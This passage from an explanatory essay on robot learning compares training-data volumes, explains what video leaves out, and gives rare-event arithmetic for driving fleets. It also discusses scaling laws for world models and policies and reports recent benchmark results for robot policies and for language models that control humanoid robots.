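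Children seem to need very few. A child who is awake 12 hours a day has had about 17,500 hours of experience by the age of four, or two years of continuous recording. GEN-1's training data are nearly 30 times as long, yet a four-year-old copes with unfamiliar objects far better than any robot. A shortage of hours can't be the whole explanation, then. But the same objection applies to language. If someone talked to the child at 250 words a minute for every waking moment, the child would hear 263 million words, 50,000 times fewer than the 13 trillion above. Language models got around their inefficiency with more text, which was cheap. (Children also feel what they touch and choose their own experiments.)

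The objection that video is abundant is harder to dismiss. YouTube alone holds a third as many years as Goldberg's figure for text and images, and the robotics company Rhoda trains its system on hundreds of millions of hours of web video. How much this helps depends on what an hour of video is worth. If R is the years of robot-like data, V the years of video and k the value of an hour of video relative to an hour of robot data, the effective total is

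R + kV

With R = 57 and V = 35,000, a k of 1/10 gives a total of about 3,560 years and a gap of 28 to 1, while a k of 1/1,000 gives 92 years and a gap of about 1,100 to 1. And k probably isn't fixed. The investor's essay describes work that the roboticist Chelsea Finn presented in 2026, in which adding human video nearly doubled a robot's success in unfamiliar settings, but only once the robot data were diverse enough.

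### What video leaves out

Most video shows what happened without recording the commands that would make a robot do the same. Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models*, describe the problem in symbols. Robot data come as pairs (o(t), a(t)) of an observation and an action. Video contains only the observations o(1), …, o(T). A program can try to fill in the rest by inferring a hidden variable z(t) that explains how each frame became the next:

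z(t) ~ q(z | o(t), o(t+1), captions)

For two frames of a hand closing on a peach, z might stand for "grasp". A second program still has to turn z into commands that move a particular gripper. Inferring z can also go wrong when something other than the person changes the scene, such as a moving camera.

Video also doesn't record force, such as how hard someone's fingers press when picking up a peach. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimeter can make a robot drop a glass of water, and thinks that recovering precise three-dimensional finger movements from ordinary video won't be possible for the foreseeable future. Some robot datasets do include force, such as RH20T, which has over 110,000 recordings of contact-rich tasks with video, force and sound.

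Robots also differ from one another. A command that closes a two-finger gripper doesn't work on a five-fingered hand, whereas text written on one computer is equally useful on any other. Researchers have still pooled over a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot in Open X-Embodiment and trained several policies on them. But Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, calls moving skills from one robot body to another "incredibly difficult".

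Collecting robot data also takes time because each recording has to happen physically, and a failure can break the robot or the object it is handling. Contributors in many places produced the well-known DROID dataset, which has 76,000 recordings across hundreds of scenes, totaling 350 hours, or about two weeks. Nearly all such recordings are deliberate demonstrations, which is one reason world models predict success too often.

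Simulation could supply unlimited hours of data with exact labels. Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk or fly but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects, because friction and small deformations are hard to measure and model. Industrial robots work around the clock, but companies save little of their data, and a robot that makes the same weld all day would add little variety.

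### A hundred rare events on the road

Driving data is plentiful, but it contains too few rare events. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. If each drives 12 hours a day, the fleet records over 2,200 years of driving annually, including the steering and braking. That is about 40 times the size of GEN-1's dataset.

Suppose that a certain kind of event, such as a pickup under tow swinging into the next lane, happens once in a million miles, and that a model needs 100 examples. The expected distance is

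100 / (1/1,000,000) = 100 million miles

Because the number of events varies by chance, a fleet must drive about 117 million miles to have a 95% probability of seeing at least 100 events. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would need over 8,000 years to drive 100 million miles. At an average of 25 mph, the fleet would need 74 days.

A hundred examples of a rare event are too few to cover the conditions in which it can occur. Divided among the 20 combinations of day or night, wet or dry road, and five ranges of speed, they average five per combination. Collecting 100 examples of each would take 2 billion miles, or four years, if all the combinations were equally common. For a combination that accounts for only 1% of the events, it would take 10 billion miles, or 20 years. There are also many kinds of rare event, some of which no engineer has thought to look for.

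The examples also have little effect on training. If each event lasts ten seconds, 100 of them make up 17 minutes in 456 years of recordings, about one part in 14 million. Engineers can search for these examples and give them more weight in training, but that doesn't add new ones.

People write about rare events because they are rare, so text covers them out of proportion to how often they happen, while a fleet's log contains each event only as often as it happens. A newspaper reports the one crash and not the thousands of uneventful trips, and investigators may then write hundreds of pages about that crash.

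### Scaling laws

Researchers can test directly whether more data and larger models help. They train models of many sizes and fit a curve to the results, called a scaling law. A common form is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of adjustable parameters in the model and D the amount of training data. A, B, α and β are constants found by fitting. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset become. Curves of this kind describe text models well, and they let engineers predict a large model's loss before training it.

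Pearce, Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models*, looked for the same pattern outside text. Their main dataset was 8.6 years of people playing *Bleeding Edge*, a four-against-four video game, recorded as images and controller inputs. A second dataset contained 14 days of people operating a robot arm. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, both as world models that predict the next image and as policies that predict the player's next action.

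Both tasks followed power laws like those for text, though the law was hard to see for policies that received images as tokens. The researchers then worked out how best to use more computing power, which is roughly proportional to model size times dataset size. Earlier work on text found that the two should grow in equal proportion.

| Model | Model size grows as | Data grow as | With 100 times the computing |
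|---|---|---|---|
| Text | C^0.5 | C^0.5 | Model 10 times larger, data 10 times |
| World model, 256 tokens per image | C^0.49 | C^0.51 | Model 10 times, data 10 times |
| World model, 540 tokens per image | C^0.62 | C^0.37 | Model 17 times, data 5 times |
| Policy, 540 tokens per image | C^0.32 | C^0.68 | Model 4 times, data 23 times |
| Policy, one vector per image | C^0.66 | C^0.34 | Model 21 times, data 5 times |

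The way a model receives its images changes how much data it should have for a given amount of computation, which has no close parallel in the text results. The estimates are rough, however. For one model, the exponent relating the best model size to computation was 0.66 with one fitting method and 0.47 with another. The first value favors spending added computation on a larger model, while the second slightly favors more data.

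The study is good evidence that nothing peculiar to images stops image prediction from improving, but it is weak evidence about robots. Pearce and colleagues deliberately used so much data that no model trained on the same example twice, and robotics lacks that much data. Their data also came from a video game, which logs every controller input exactly and has no real friction.

### From lower loss to better driving

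Lambert and colleagues found that a world model with a lower loss doesn't always lead to more successful actions. Pearce and colleagues argue that reports of a weak link between loss and performance come from small, fixed datasets, where models can overfit. They reanalyzed an earlier study of Atari and NetHack policies that used plentiful data, and found a correlation between loss and game score stronger than −0.94 in every game. For world models, they found a correlation of about 0.8 between loss and the quality of the generated video.

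The result for policies is convincing within those games. The result for world models doesn't address Lambert and colleagues' concern, because it measures video quality instead of control.

Waymo's study *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) measured driving as well as forecasting. The researchers used increasing amounts of computation to train a series of models to forecast how several road users will move. They then gave each model the same small amount of extra training to turn it into a driving policy that follows a route. In closed loop, the number of failures fell as a power law in the computation used for the original forecasting training. The researchers conclude that open-loop results can be a good guide to closed-loop driving.

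Waymo compared larger and smaller versions of one design, so a lower error was more likely to reflect better forecasting. In the comparison of seven published planners, distance from the human driver's path was only weakly related to closed-loop performance, but those planners had different designs, and each could get a low error in its own way. Engineers can therefore reasonably use open-loop loss to decide whether to train a bigger version of the same model, but should be more careful about using it to choose between different models.

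A power law also means that each improvement takes more computation than the last. Suppose ten times the computation halves the number of failures. Reducing failures 1,000-fold would then take ten steps, or 10 billion times the computation. The curve also combines all kinds of failure, so it can fall steadily while one rare kind stays as common as before.

There is less evidence of this kind for robot hands. GEN-1's total of half a million hours does not by itself establish a scaling law, which requires several models trained on different amounts of data and tested on the same tasks. A more informative observation about the role of data comes from Physical Intelligence, which develops robot policies and had bet that world models would handle new tasks much better than VLAs. According to the investor's essay, this was true at first, but the company's own VLA caught up as more data came in.

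### General models in control of robots

The newest robot policies have improved quickly. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable VLA. Over more than 200 tasks, its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than its predecessor's, depending on the type of task, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports gains on three tasks that depend on contact. Success rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan.

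At two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid robot running the model picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, with 96% success. Few robot models have passed a test like this, on real objects in a working factory. But 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that the company didn't disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the speed of the line. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a container of 20 would have no mistakes only 44% of the time. For comparison, Ambi's machines drop a package a few times an hour. At about seven seconds per package, three drops an hour would be a success rate of 99.4%, though on a narrower task and with much conventional engineering.

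General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test with a simulated humanoid that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model got five practice episodes, could keep only the notes and code it wrote, and was then tested on ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

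The results varied greatly between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But over 90 episodes, the models together got only five dishes into a dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Fitting a part also requires contact, so contact alone doesn't explain the failures. Cloth and awkwardly placed dishes may be harder because they can move in many more ways.

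The test shows that a model can adapt to an unfamiliar body with very little practice, which one would not expect from Goldberg's calculation. It doesn't show that the same actions would work on a real robot, because a simulator generates the contact forces. Like the factory trial, it also measures how well a policy acts rather than how accurately a model predicts, and feedback can make up for poor predictions.

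Results from RoboColiseum, another simulated benchmark, show a similar weakness. Four leading general models beat specialized robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than a specialized policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. One model recognized a pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it easily when told to hold the handles. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80% and the average time rose from 33 to 58 minutes.

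*OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was briefly the top-rated model on a robot-control benchmark, ahead of policies built for robots. However, it had to stop for seconds at a time to reason, which is too long to react to a slipping peach. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), Astra selected the right objects 90% of the time on a real two-armed robot, compared with 30% for conventional control software. Each episode cost about $5.

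One way around the delay is to have other software handle physical contact. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Astra directed a real humanoid robot to tidy a kitchen it had never seen or been trained for. The model chose among ready-made skills, such as picking up objects and opening drawers, and used stored images to remember where things were. This division of labor works well, but it doesn't show how well Astra itself could control a grasp.

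### What more data would fix

The Robot Report describes a heated debate between roboticists who want more data and those who would rely more on engineering. Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang are on the optimistic side and expect humanoids to replace factory workers or serve as butlers within a few years.

If most of the remaining error is in A/N^α and B/D^β, larger models and datasets will remove it. The power laws for games and driving support this view, as does the fact that Physical Intelligence's VLA caught up. Language models support it as well, because they improved with scale even though critics thought that they, too, needed more built-in structure. Robots could then collect data while doing useful work, as Waymo's and Ambi's machines already do, and learn related skills from it.

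No amount of data reduces E, which depends on what the model receives as input. Suppose that 20% of peaches are damp and slip, and that the camera can't show which. The best possible log-loss for predicting a slip is then

−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50

A million more videos would leave the prediction error at 0.50, while a fingertip sensor that detects moisture could bring it close to zero. The case for better sensing is therefore strong where force or friction determines the outcome, and it doesn't depend on doubts about scaling.

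The case for built-in structure is mainly that it reduces how much data a model needs. In the experiments with tossed cubes, representing the points of contact greatly reduced the number of tosses required. This is valuable while robot data are scarce, but would matter less if they became as easy to obtain as text. Karcini and colleagues instead emphasize tools that convert existing video, human motion and simulation into actions and rewards a robot can learn from, in effect aiming to raise k.

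Goldberg proposes combining learning with conventional engineering to make robots reliable enough for commercial work, so that they can collect data while doing it. This approach has put thousands of self-driving cars on the road, but no robot hand is yet used for comparable work that would expose it to the variety of objects in an ordinary kitchen.
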